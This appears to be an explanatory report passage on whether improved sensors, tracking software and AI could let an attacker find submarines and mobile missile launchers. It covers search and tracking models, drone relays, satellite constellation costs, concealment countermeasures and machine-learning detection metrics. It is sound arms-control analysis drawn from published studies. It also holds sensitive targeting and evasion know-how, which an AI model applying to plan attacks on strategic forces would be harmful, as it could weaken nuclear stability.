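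This supports much of the concern about AI. Doubling the sweep width raises the chance of finding all five boats within 60 days about fivefold, to 45%. In the formula, that has the same effect as sending ten more attack submarines, and the United States has only about 50. In a conventional war lasting months, a modest improvement in software could put most of a submarine force at risk.

In a one-week crisis the same improvement hardly matters, because the chance of finding all five boats rises only from about one in 75,000 to one in 3,000. For a 90% chance of finding them all within a week, each attack submarine would need a sweep width of nearly 700 kilometres, almost as wide as the zone it is searching.

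The result also depends heavily on the assumed detection range. Stefanick uses 10 kilometres, but the Chinese estimates for a towed array in the Miyako Strait were only 1 to 6 kilometres for a slow submarine. If the true range were 5 kilometres, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would fall below 1%, and doubling the sweep width would only bring it back to about 10%.

Other assumptions favour the attacker whether or not the sonar improves. One is that the navy knows where the missile submarines patrol. If some could slip into the neighbouring ocean and the area to search doubled, the benefit of doubling the sweep width would disappear. Another is that nobody attacks or harasses the searchers. An attack submarine that finds its target must also hold on to it while the others keep looking.

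The campaign also assumes no false alarms. Forrest (1987) points out in *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* that the standard random-search models allow no time for checking them. Suppose an attack submarine meets one false contact in every ten hours of searching and spends five hours on each. It would then need 15 hours to do ten hours of searching, and about 280 days to have a 95% chance of finding each boat. Doubling the sweep width would also double the number of false contacts per hour of searching, so the search would be only 1.5 times as fast. Software that could dismiss a false contact in minutes would recover most of the time lost to false contacts.

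American missile submarines are much harder to find because their patrol areas are at least ten times as large. Ten searchers with the same sweep width would need about 625 days to reach a coverage of 1 over 30 million square kilometres. If they could detect a boat only within 1.8 kilometres, as in the earlier sonar example for an American submarine, they would need more than nine years.

### Keeping hold of a submarine

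Given those search times, Stefanick considers it more plausible for an attacker to start trailing missile submarines in peacetime, as they leave port, which avoids the search. But trailing is difficult because passive sonar usually gives the direction of a sound without a reliable distance. Forrest shows that a boat needs at least four bearings to work out a target's course, because there are four unknowns, two for the target's position and two for its velocity. If the boat keeps to a steady course and speed, however, no number of bearings is enough, because a slow target nearby and a faster one farther away can produce exactly the same bearings. The boat has to turn or change speed to tell them apart.

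To trail another submarine for weeks, a submarine must be able to manoeuvre at least as fast as its target without making enough noise to be detected. American submarines could do this against Soviet boats in the Cold War. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

A tag fixed to the hull would in theory make searching and trailing unnecessary. But the defender would also detect any signal strong enough for a distant attacker to receive, and underwater robots could inspect the hull before each patrol.

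If the attacker loses contact, it must act quickly. Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, analysed a search for a target that someone has seen once and that may since have moved in any direction. By the time the searcher arrives, the target could be anywhere in a circle that is still growing. The odds depend on:

*k* = π*u*²*T*/(*vW*)

Here *u* is the target's top speed, *T* is the delay before the search starts, and *v* and *W* are the searcher's speed and sweep width. The ratio compares the area of the circle when the search starts with the area the searcher could have swept during the delay. If the search lasts as long as the delay, the chance of success is about three-quarters at *k* = 0.5 and about half at *k* = 1. Searching for longer adds little, because the circle grows faster than the searcher can cover it.

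Suppose an aircraft can search 400 square kilometres an hour for a submarine that can move at up to 5 knots. The aircraft has about an even chance of finding the submarine if it arrives an hour and a half late. If it arrives 12 hours late, *k* is about 8, and even in Morse's simpler version of the model the aircraft can never cover more than about 3% of the circle. With twice the sweep width, it could arrive three hours late and still have about an even chance.

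### From contacts to tracks

Aircraft, drones and seabed sensors may detect a submarine only occasionally, so a tracking program has to combine their reports. Each detection produces a contact, a short message giving an estimated position, a time and an area of uncertainty. The program calculates where each known target could have gone since its last contact, an area that grows until another contact arrives. It then matches the new contact to an existing track, a step called association. If no track fits, the program may start a new one.

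The area where a submarine could be grows quickly after it is last detected. Suppose it can move at up to 5 knots, and each look at the sea produces, on average, one false contact per 10,000 square kilometres. After three hours, the submarine could be anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometres, with a 22% chance of at least one false contact in that area. After 12 hours, it could be anywhere in about 39,000 square kilometres, with an average of four false contacts. The program may then have to choose among five contacts, of which at most one is real.

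A wrong choice makes the next one harder, because the program moves the track to the false contact and searches around the wrong place while the real submarine gets farther away. A few false contacts can also line up by chance to resemble a moving submarine, creating a false track that operators can't tell from a real one without more data.

Computing power helps with part of this. A program can keep several possible sequences of contacts and delay choosing until it has compared how well each fits a submarine's movements. If each look produces five contacts, and the sensors may also have missed the submarine, ten looks give about 60 million possible sequences.

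But even unlimited computing may not be enough. Stefanick cites 1988 theoretical work by Belkin, Schweiter and Wenocur, which found that a tracker can become unstable and lose its targets once the density of false alarms passes a certain level. A computer may be able to score every sequence of contacts, but when false contacts are dense enough, many wrong sequences fit as well as the right one, and the contacts don't contain the information needed to choose between them.

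That level varies with the sensors, the sea and the target. Tracking gets worse as sensors miss the target more often or the target moves faster, and improves when several independent sensors look frequently. AI could therefore help by rejecting false contacts before they reach the tracker, or by detecting more of the real ones. Running the tracker on a faster computer would not supply missing information.

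### Detecting before tracking, or tracking before detecting

In detect-before-track processing, a sensor sends only contacts, which are signals above a detection threshold, and discards the rest. A track-before-detect program also uses the fainter measurements. It adds up the evidence along each path that a submarine could have followed and reports a target only when one path stands out.

Suppose a faint echo is twice as likely to appear if a submarine is there as if it isn't. One echo is weak evidence, but ten along the same path multiply the odds that a submarine is there by 2^10, or about 1,000. A tracking program must also account for how many paths it has examined. Among a million possible paths, noise alone could produce up to about 1,000 with evidence that strong.

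*Incorporating Performance Prediction Uncertainty into Detection and Tracking* (2019) describes such a program, called the Likelihood Ratio Tracker. Engineers applied it to an active sonar system that was supposed to detect and locate a submarine with a single pulse but had not done so reliably. The tracker combines several responses that are too weak to count individually. *Effect of environmental prediction uncertainty on target detection* (2019) reports tests on simulated data from a multistatic sonar. The tracker performed better when given predictions of how well the sonar would work in local conditions, even when those predictions had large errors.

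Sending raw sensor data to the tracker requires far more communication than sending only contacts. An array of 100 hydrophones, each taking 2,000 samples a second at 16 bits, produces 3.2 million bits a second, or about 35 gigabytes a day. A contact might fit into 100 bytes, so sending one every minute would take about 144 kilobytes a day, roughly 1/240,000 as much. Processing on board can narrow the gap, but the tracker cannot use any data that the sensor discards.

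This matters most for sensors far from home. A country defending its own waters can send raw data ashore through seabed cables. An attacker's drones in the same waters would have to send it by sound, which carries little data underwater, or come up to use radio. If the drones send only contacts, they leave out some of the faint signals that better software might have used.

### A relay of underwater drones

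Baker (2024) argues in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that drones are radically changing the ocean's transparency and can detect and shadow vessels, including missile submarines. Drones might therefore make up for the shortage of attack submarines, but their limited endurance is one obstacle. Stefanick cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy which calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. That is about 12 and a half days of travel, so following a submarine through a long patrol would take a relay of drones.

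Stefanick estimates how many drones a navy would need to follow a submarine by handing it over from one drone to another. The submarine chooses its own route, so a drone might need to hand it over anywhere in the patrol area, and a replacement must always be close enough to receive its signal. If drones can signal to one another over 10 kilometres, a navy could place them on a grid with that spacing, one for every 100 square kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more under repair or travelling to and from their stations.

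The number of drones needed varies with the inverse square of the signalling range, which sets the distance between them. The relay would need 400,000 drones at a range of 5 kilometres, but only 1,000 at 100 kilometres. Stefanick considers even 10 kilometres optimistic, because it would require a loud signal that the missile submarine could probably hear.

Longer-lasting batteries would therefore not reduce the size of the grid, but a different way of summoning replacements might. For instance, a drone could release a small buoy that signals to a satellite, so its replacements could wait hundreds of kilometres apart. However, the defender might detect the transmission, and a replacement would still have to intercept a moving submarine before the first drone ran out of energy. The replacement would then have to detect the submarine using a small sonar mounted close to its own noisy machinery.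 The estimate is a strong argument against relays that depend on underwater sound, but a weaker one against drones in general.

### Defending a bastion

Missile submarines in a bastion have defenses nearby, and their navy can use the same sensors and software to find the attack submarines hunting them. Analysts can use the random-search formula to test Stefanick's expectation that protection will improve faster than the threat, because a submarine searching an area also risks passing the defender's sensors.

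If both kinds of detection happen at random, the chance that the defender succeeds first is the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Each attack submarine in Stefanick's campaign sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Suppose a seabed sensor can detect it only within 2 kilometres. The sensor has a sweep width of 4 kilometres, so as the submarine moves past at 10 kilometres an hour, the sensor in effect searches 40 square kilometres an hour. With 45 sensors in a zone, the total is 1,800, and the chance that the defender detects the attack submarine first is:

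1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%.

If better software doubles the attack submarine's sweep width, this falls to 82%. If the same software also doubles the range of the seabed sensors, it returns to 90%. Equal progress in processing leaves the odds unchanged. The defender gains only if it adds or improves sensors faster than the attacker improves its sonar or sends more submarines. Seabed sensors close to shore should be easier to add than nuclear submarines.

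The defender has other advantages. A missile submarine can sail past friendly sensors to draw any submarine trailing it into their range. Cold War analysts called this delousing. It lets the defender check a known place instead of searching at random. If the defender controls the air, its aircraft can then pursue the trailing submarine. The defender can also lay remote-controlled mines, and its drones can recharge near their patrol areas.

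Russia and China are building such defences. Stefanick describes Russia's Harmony project, a network of seabed sensors with a control centre on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese system with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, that makes it harder for American and allied submarines to hide.

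Decoys are another option. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat-V, an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and mislead searchers. How much decoys help depends on whether the searcher can recognise them. With four in a zone, an attack submarine would meet one about every 31 days. If it took two days to recognise each decoy, its search would take only about 6% longer. But if it could not tell decoys from a real submarine, and each of the two attack submarines followed the first target it found, there would be a 60% chance that both would follow decoys.

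AI that recognises sounds could therefore help an attacker considerably here. The defender could also use generative AI to produce more convincing false signals, though Stefanick expects only a modest improvement on decoys that play recordings. The defender's sensors also stay in the same waters all year and can record its own submarines there, which should provide better training data than a visiting attacker could collect.

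There is less evidence that defenders have already gained the advantage. The Hoover Institution's *Submarines* finds that American submarines are still quite good at evading detection, although Chinese anti-submarine scouting is improving. Fixed sensors are also vulnerable. Stefanick notes that Russia has developed specialised ways to disrupt Norway's undersea network, and an attacker could try the same against the cables in a bastion.

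*Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, is more pessimistic about hiding submarines. It looks ahead to the 2050s and warns that defeating future detection methods may be impossible. Stefanick's forecast mainly covers the next 20 years, so the two forecasts differ most on the period after that, when submarines now being built will still be in service.

The defender's advantage also depends on staying near home. A Chinese missile submarine that sails through the Miyako Strait into the Pacific leaves China's sensors and air cover behind. It then has to pass sensors that the United States and Japan operate near their own bases, and there the attacker has the cables to shore and years of local recordings.

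## Satellite coverage models for mobile missile launchers

A mobile launcher on an open road lacks the concealment that the ocean gives a deep, slow submarine, and a good satellite camera or radar can pick out an 18-metre vehicle from orbit. The launcher is protected instead by gaps in satellite coverage. A satellite in low orbit can see any one place for only a few minutes, and before the next one arrives the launcher may have driven into a tunnel or joined a line of lorries. Several analysts have calculated how many satellites an attacker would need to close those gaps, and what they would cost.

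### Cloud, darkness and two kinds of radar

Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30% of the time on average, and less in some places and seasons. An attacker who needs to see many sites at once has far fewer usable hours. Hourly weather records for 2021 show that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for only 64 hours, or 0.7% of the year. This is close to the 0.8% expected if each site were visible 30% of the time, independently of the others (0.3^4).

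Commercial operators can now photograph the same place much more often. WorldView-3, launched in 2014, cost nearly $600 million and could photograph a place again after just over a day at best, according to Air University, the US Air Force's college system. By 2024, the company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites, each costing under $5 million, which as a group could photograph a target about six times a day at a resolution of half a metre. Planet also had more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that covered the whole Earth daily, but at a resolution of 4 metres, so a launcher would appear as a row of four or five pixels. None of these satellites can photograph the ground through cloud.

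Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works through cloud and darkness, but it builds up each image as the satellite moves, so a parked launcher appears sharp while a moving one is blurred. The moving launcher's image also shifts sideways by its distance from the radar, multiplied by its speed towards the radar and divided by the satellite's speed. A launcher 1,500 kilometres away and approaching at 5 metres a second would appear about a kilometre from its true position.

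Moving-target radar (GMTI) detects vehicles by the frequency shift their motion causes in the radar echo, so it cannot detect a parked launcher. Slow launchers are also hard to detect, because the satellite passes over the ground at about 24,000 kilometres an hour and their own motion changes that relative speed by less than one part in a thousand. The radar measures only movement towards or away from itself, so it also misses a launcher driving across its line of sight.

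The two kinds of radar therefore work best together. Operators can follow a launcher with moving-target radar and, when it disappears, take a SAR image of its last known location. If the image shows a parked launcher, they have kept the track; otherwise, they must start searching.

### How far a launcher can go between looks

A launcher that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after its last sighting could be anywhere in a circle of area:

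A = π(*vt*)²

A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 16 kilometres in 24 minutes, so after going unseen for that long it could be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres. Halving the time unseen reduces the area to a quarter.

The table shows how this affects an attacker. It assumes one vehicle per square kilometre that the radar could mistake for the launcher, which is within the range used in the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007). The last column uses the method from *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) by the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin, which assumes that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres and that a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrives in 14 minutes. The lower number of warheads covers only the roads, at China's average density of 0.17 kilometres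 of road per square kilometre. The higher number covers the whole area, as an attacker would have to do where roads are very dense.

| Time from last look to missile launch | Distance travelled | Area at launch | Similar vehicles | Warheads needed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 804 km² | about 800 | 60–122 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 140 | 24–49 |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 35 | 15–30 |
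| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² | 1 or 2 | 9–19 |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 km | 0.04 km² | almost none | 8–17 |

Frequent satellite observations help the attacker most in telling the launcher from other traffic. They help less with destroying it, because the launcher keeps driving while the attacker's missile is in flight. Li calculates that destroying it would take 8 to 16 warheads even if the attacker knew its exact position when firing. It would take only two to four if the launcher were travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, the Chinese speed limit on the lowest grade of road in rough country.

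In 2007 the United States had far more warheads than it needed to attack China's mobile launchers this way. Li assumed a force of about 20 launchers, and attacking each with 16 warheads would have used 320 of the more than 3,000 that the United States then deployed. China now has 132 mobile intercontinental launchers. If they moved at 40 kilometres an hour, the same method implies that attacking them would take about 1,060 to 2,110 warheads, and the United States has a total of about 1,770 deployed.

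Updating a missile in flight with the launcher's new position would reduce the number of warheads needed for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with them. Its ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into flight.

### Twenty-one satellites, and the price of more

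The Congressional Budget Office examined designs for Space Radar, a constellation that the Pentagon hoped to start launching around 2015. The largest design had 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, each with a 40-square-metre antenna. It would have cost $66 billion to $94 billion in 2007 dollars, including 20 years of operation.

On average, one of these satellites would have been in position to image a chosen spot in North Korea at 1-metre resolution within about four minutes. Following a vehicle would have been much harder. The analysts simulated a target moving at 10 metres a second among similar vehicles, observed every ten seconds with a 95% chance of detection each time. The average track lasted between one and four minutes. With 100-square-metre antennas on a constellation of nine satellites, it lasted five or six minutes.

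That simulation made tracking harder in one respect than it would be in practice, because its target moved at random. A real launcher mostly keeps to roads, and better tracking software could use the road map and the details of each radar echo. But no software could have maintained a track while no satellite had the target in view.

Better software could have improved detection more than extra satellites. To find a slow vehicle, the radar's processor has to estimate the echoes from the ground and subtract them. With cautious assumptions about this processing, 21 satellites could have seen a launcher moving at 5 metres a second in North Korea at most 7% of the time. With processing close to the theoretical limit, they could have seen it about 64% of the time. For the remaining 36%, no satellite would have been in a position to see the launcher, so better software could not have helped. For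 a nine-satellite constellation, the same improvement in processing would have cut the average wait from 151 minutes to 8.

The study also fitted a curve to the share of time that at least one of *N* satellites could image a given place at 1-metre resolution:

share of time = 1 − exp(−0.0158*N*)

This has the same form as the random-search formula for submarines, for a similar reason: each new satellite spends part of its time viewing areas that another can already see. Twenty-one satellites give 28% coverage, averaged over most of the inhabited world. Reaching 75% takes 88 satellites, and 90% takes about 150. At a resolution of 0.1 metres, 75% takes about 300. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each additional satellite of this kind costs about $1 billion.

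An attacker would need far more than 75%. To have a 90% chance of finding all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance of finding each one, if each is found independently. Extending the curve to 99.9% gives about 440 satellites, which would only put every launcher in view at one moment. The attacker would still have to identify which vehicles are launchers.

A satellite also cannot watch everything within its view. One of the 40-square-metre radars could cover roughly 7,000 to 12,000 square kilometres if it checked the whole area every ten seconds, depending on the processing. Watching all of North Korea this often would take 10 to 17 satellites overhead at once. Each could run its radar at full power for only 30 minutes of a 105-minute orbit.

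The Congressional Budget Office also calculated how many radar satellites would be needed to find a launcher that had just fired. Infrared satellites would detect the missile, and the radar satellites would then have three or four minutes to find the launcher before its crew drove it away. A 95% chance of a radar satellite arriving in time would require 35 to 50 of them. This would help against a launcher that would reload and fire again, but a disarming strike has to find launchers before they fire.

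### A launcher on Chinese roads

Li examined how a launcher's driver could respond to a similar 21-satellite constellation. The launcher carries a DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile, and moves at 20 kilometres an hour. Each satellite can observe it for about 13 minutes before the next takes over. In principle, the constellation covers 96% of the area of interest, and the radar can detect movement as slow as 2.4 kilometres an hour.

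Roadside objects remove much of that coverage. A satellite low in the sky views the road from the side, so a building or a hill can block its view. Three-storey buildings 3 metres from the launcher hide it from any satellite less than 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the strong echo from the ground directly below blinds the radar. That leaves a 19-degree band, and Li estimates the radar has less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. The chance is slightly better beside a hillside sloping at 45 degrees, but the radar has almost no chance on a road lined with trees on both sides.

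Turning also breaks the track, because around most turns the launcher briefly drives straight across the radar's line of sight, where the radar can't detect it. Even on a straight road, a launcher crossing the line of sight can stay undetected for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres. The radar can pick it up again on an empty road, but may pick up a different vehicle at a busy junction.

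Li's third measure is to make the launcher reflect less of the radar beam back to the satellite. Engineers describe the strength of a radar echo by an equivalent area, and Li assumes 10 square metres for an ordinary launcher. A flat-sided metal cover would deflect most of the beam away from the satellite. Reducing the area to 2 square metres would shorten the radar's range from 2,800 to 1,970 kilometres, so each satellite would cover less ground and the attacker would need 50 satellites instead of 21. At 0.2 square metres the attacker would need 200, and at the theoretical minimum of 0.01 square metres, 2,139.

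That last number should be treated with caution, because it comes from a calculation of how the cover's edges scatter radar waves, and Li accepts that the front of the vehicle would reflect more. The attacker could also make up for an echo one-fifth as strong by multiplying the radar's power or antenna area by five. The tricks with buildings and junctions are harder to counter, because a stronger radar doesn't help. The attacker would need several satellites viewing the same road from different directions.

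Li therefore concluded that driving around would not save 20 launchers whose positions the United States knew, but that the planned satellites would not keep track of them if China took simple precautions.

### Why the estimates differ

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined the steps that earlier studies had treated separately. It simulated various satellite constellations, modelled how an attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' locations grows between looks, and calculated how the attacker would cover the resulting areas with warheads, against both a major nuclear power and a weaker one. It found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It also found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat such a system.

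The price is consistent with the 2007 study, in which 21 satellites cost $66 billion to $94 billion over 20 years. That is between $3 billion and $4.5 billion per satellite, so 50 would cost about $160 billion to $220 billion before inflation.

| Model | Task | Satellites | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | See a given place 75% of the time at 1-metre resolution | 88 | Each place considered alone, with no limit on power |
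| Congressional Budget Office | Reach a North Korean launcher minutes after it fires | 35–50 | Infrared satellites give the location |
| Li | Follow a DF-31 launcher at 20 km/h | 21, rising to 2,139 with a stealth cover | Nearly all-round view from each satellite |
| MacDonald | Track launchers well enough to attack them | 50 or more | No effective countermeasures |

The models disagree partly because they assume different fields of view for the radar. Li's satellites can look almost all the way around, while the Congressional Budget Office's can look only within a 90-degree sector unless they turn. The same number of satellites therefore gives 96% coverage in Li's model but 40% to 67% in the Congressional Budget Office's, even with optimistic assumptions about turning and processing. Li's constellation is more capable only until the launcher's driver starts to evade it.

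The wider dispute is about whether to judge satellites alone or together with the systems that support them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a revolution in remote sensing had undercut concealment as a way of protecting nuclear forces. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, lists systems that now supplement satellites, including drones that circle outside enemy airspace, unattended ground sensors that can recognise vehicles by sound or vibration, and AI that sorts the data. A drone could follow a launcher through a gap in satellite coverage.

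A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that this literature plays down the gaps in satellite coverage. If gaps recur every few tens of minutes, a launcher can repeatedly move tens of kilometres unseen. The proposal adds that two sensors may duplicate each other's coverage instead of filling the gaps. For example, two radar satellites passing over together cover little more than one would.

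Press's criticism of the satellite models is fair, because the Congressional Budget Office left out other sensors for simplicity. But those sensors have limits too. Drones and aircraft can't fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and they would face air defences in war. Someone has to plant ground sensors, which cover only the places where they are planted. All these sensors work best against a launcher that is near a border or whose usual routes the attacker already knows.

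### Cheaper satellites

The 2007 models assumed large, expensive satellites, but smaller, cheaper ones have since become available. By late 2024, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites weighing 85 kilograms each. They cost $5 million to $10 million apiece and could produce images at 0.25-metre resolution. At least four other companies planned constellations at under $15 million per satellite. At the Falcon Heavy rocket's price of about $1,500 a kilogram, launching one ICEYE satellite would cost around $130,000.

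If the 2007 curve applied to these small satellites, 88 of them would cost about $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion instead of $88 billion. Small satellites usually fly lower and cover less ground, so more than 88 would be needed. Even so, frequent imaging of a few chosen places has become much cheaper.

The price of watching a large area has fallen much less. A radar's scanning speed depends on its transmitting power multiplied by its antenna area. That product was 400 kilowatt-square-metres for the satellites in the 2007 study and is about 4 for ICEYE's. It would therefore take roughly 100 small satellites to scan as much ground as one large one. They would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion in total, compared with about $1 billion for the large satellite. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 makes the small satellites look somewhat cheaper by comparison.

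Small antennas also make it harder to distinguish a slow vehicle from the ground. Canada's RADARSAT-2, with an antenna of 20 square metres, used new algorithms to detect cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour. ICEYE's antenna is less than a tenth of that size. A fleet of such satellites could often check whether a launcher was still parked in a known place, but would be less useful for following it once it left. Fetter and Sankaran nevertheless think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could persistently cover the Earth's surface.

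Satellite communications have improved too. In 2007, a detailed moving-target scan of a wide area would have produced about 18 billion bits a second. Sending the data through one channel of NASA's relay satellites would have taken 40 to 180 minutes, long enough to make a track useless. That delay is now avoidable, because one Starlink communications satellite, which costs about $250,000, has a capacity of 20 billion bits a second.

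Military programmes have a poor record on cost. In the late 1990s, the planners of Discoverer II, an American programme of 24 satellites for detecting moving targets, expected each satellite to cost $100 million and the whole system to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the programme in 2000. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 similar satellites would cost seven to nine times the planners' figure for the whole system. Congress also stopped a later plan for near-continuous global radar coverage because of its cost.

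China and the United States have since turned to larger numbers of smaller satellites. Fetter and Sankaran reported in 2024 that China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. The US Space Development Agency had begun building its own constellations. These satellites are mainly for conventional war, where finding most of an enemy's vehicles is useful, but they could still make a government worry about its nuclear launchers.

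### Countermeasures and the replies to them

The simplest countermeasure is a timetable of satellite passes. In *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem*, the analyst Scott LaFoy describes using free software and a home computer to predict when commercial optical satellites could see the North Korean port of Sinpo. A state with its own tracking radars could make better predictions. Li suggests that China move a few launchers at a time in peacetime, in cloudy weather and between satellite passes, and keep the warheads elsewhere until it needs them. An attacker would have to track every move continuously. But satellites can adjust their orbits to make the timetable wrong, and a constellation of several hundred would leave few gaps in coverage.

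Radar satellites look from the side, so they can see beneath a shelter that blocks a camera overhead. North Korea put an awning over the dock at Sinpo where it kept a missile submarine, and 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine at North Korea’s Sinpo* (2020) showed the boat underneath. Radar could also detect a launcher under a light canopy, but not one behind metal or rock.

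Tunnels solve that problem, but they are hard to dig in secret. The National Interest's *North Korea's Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* points out that satellites can watch for heaps of debris, power lines and roads strong enough to carry a launcher. An attacker who has found the entrances can watch them or try to block them. But satellite images don't show how many launchers are inside, or which of several exits they will use.

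Launchers also have to leave their tunnels to fire, unless the tunnel was built for firing from inside. In one Chinese exercise Li describes, the crew took 27 minutes to prepare a launch. If a satellite spotted the launcher ten minutes into its preparations, a missile with a 14-minute flight would arrive about three minutes before the crew could fire, provided the attacker took almost no time to decide. A crew that could fire within ten minutes of leaving its shelter would be safe from that missile even if a satellite saw it at once.

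Disguise may be the hardest countermeasure to defeat. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. China's DF-31 launcher is a more awkward shape, but Li estimates that its width and weight are within the limits for standard Chinese roads and that its length is only slightly over. Recognition software may find differences that people miss, such as unusual escorts or routes, but a defender can respond by sending real lorries along the same routes. The surest way to counter disguise is to follow the vehicle from the moment it leaves its base, which again requires an unbroken track.

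Decoys do the opposite by making an ordinary vehicle look like a launcher. They also work against satellites that locate radio transmitters. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one, with generative AI producing convincing messages. Crews can also communicate by landline or laser, which emit no radio signal.

A defender can also attack the satellites. The New Atlantis' *China's Space Ambitions—and Ours* reports that articles in Chinese military journals have discussed jamming space-based radar. Radars that steer their beams electronically can cancel some of this interference, and jamming warns the attacker that something may be happening. But successful jamming hides every launcher in the area at once, so the attacker's failures to detect them are correlated.

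Shooting down satellites made more sense when there were few of them. After China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, the Nautilus Institute's *Assessing China's ASAT Program* estimated that China would need at least 20 launch vehicles to be sure of destroying six or seven satellites. At that rate, it would have needed about 65 launch vehicles to destroy 21 satellites and more than 900 to destroy 300, though its weapons have had nearly two decades to improve. The owner can also replace lost satellites quickly. SpaceX, for example, has launched up to 60 Starlink satellites on a single rocket.

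The defender spends less in most of these exchanges, since a stand of trees or a false radio is cheaper than a satellite. The defender can also save its best countermeasures for war. Fetter and Sankaran think a long conventional war might give the attacker time to learn and adapt to them, but a short crisis probably would not.

### A small country and a large one

North Korea is the easier case for an attacker. The 21-satellite constellation could have imaged 1.27 million square kilometres a day there at 1-metre resolution, enough to cover the country's roughly 120,000 square kilometres about ten times. Drones can also observe it from over the sea on both sides. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington counts about 15 to 20 North Korean missile operating bases, so the attacker knows where many launcher journeys would begin.

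Those bases are built to make the next step difficult. At one of them, Sangnam-ni, CSIS identifies a hardened drive-through shelter and what is probably an underground facility, about 2.6 kilometres up an isolated mountain valley. The valley limits where a launcher can go, which helps a satellite or drone watching its mouth, but it also means a launcher need not travel far between cover and a place to fire. Even ten full sweeps a day leave more than two hours between looks, in which a launcher could drive about 90 kilometres. The attacker would have to concentrate on the valleys and roads it considered most likely, and would miss any launcher that had already moved elsewhere. Inside Science, reporting on Lieber's case for tracking North Korean missiles, also lists data volume and North Korean countermeasures as limits.

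China is about 80 times larger and already had 1.68 million kilometres of standard roads at the time of Li's study. If the same constellation spent all its radar time on China, it could image at most about 7.6 million square kilometres a day, which is less than the country's area. Drones off the coast can't see launchers a thousand kilometres inland. In 2007 the DF-31's limited range narrowed the area an attacker had to search, because a missile fired from deep inside China could not reach the continental United States. Launchers carrying longer-range missiles can hide in more of the country and still reach their targets.

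## Experiments with machine learning on sonar and satellite images

When a satellite photographs a road with a missile launcher on it, a person or a program still has to find the launcher in the image. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, points out that Lieber and Press skipped this step in their study of North Korea and counted any launcher in view as found. They estimated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the country's roads on up to 50 passes a day, and that eight drones could watch about 97% of them continuously.

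Researchers have tested how well machine learning can find targets in satellite images and sonar recordings. Many published scores are above 90%, but most come from small datasets or simulations that are easier than a real search.

### How a detector learns, and how to score it

Most image detectors are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with images that people have labelled, for example as "launcher" or "other vehicle". The network scores each image for how likely it is to show a launcher. The training program compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then choose a score above which the detector will report a launcher, and test the detector on images it was not trained on.

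Three measures matter for a search:

- Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector reports.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly reports as launchers.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are real launchers.

Precision depends on how rare launchers are. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the proportion of objects that are launchers, then:

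precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Research papers most often report a detector's accuracy, the share of all objects it labels correctly, but this figure is nearly useless when launchers are so rare. In the earlier example of one million truck-sized objects, 100 of them launchers, a slightly better detector with 99% recall and the same 0.1% false-positive rate would return 99 launchers and about 1,000 false reports. Its precision would be only 9%, although its accuracy would be 99.9%. A program that never reported a launcher would have an even higher accuracy of 99.99%.

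Better recall would add at most one launcher. The false-positive rate makes far more difference:

| False-positive rate | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% |

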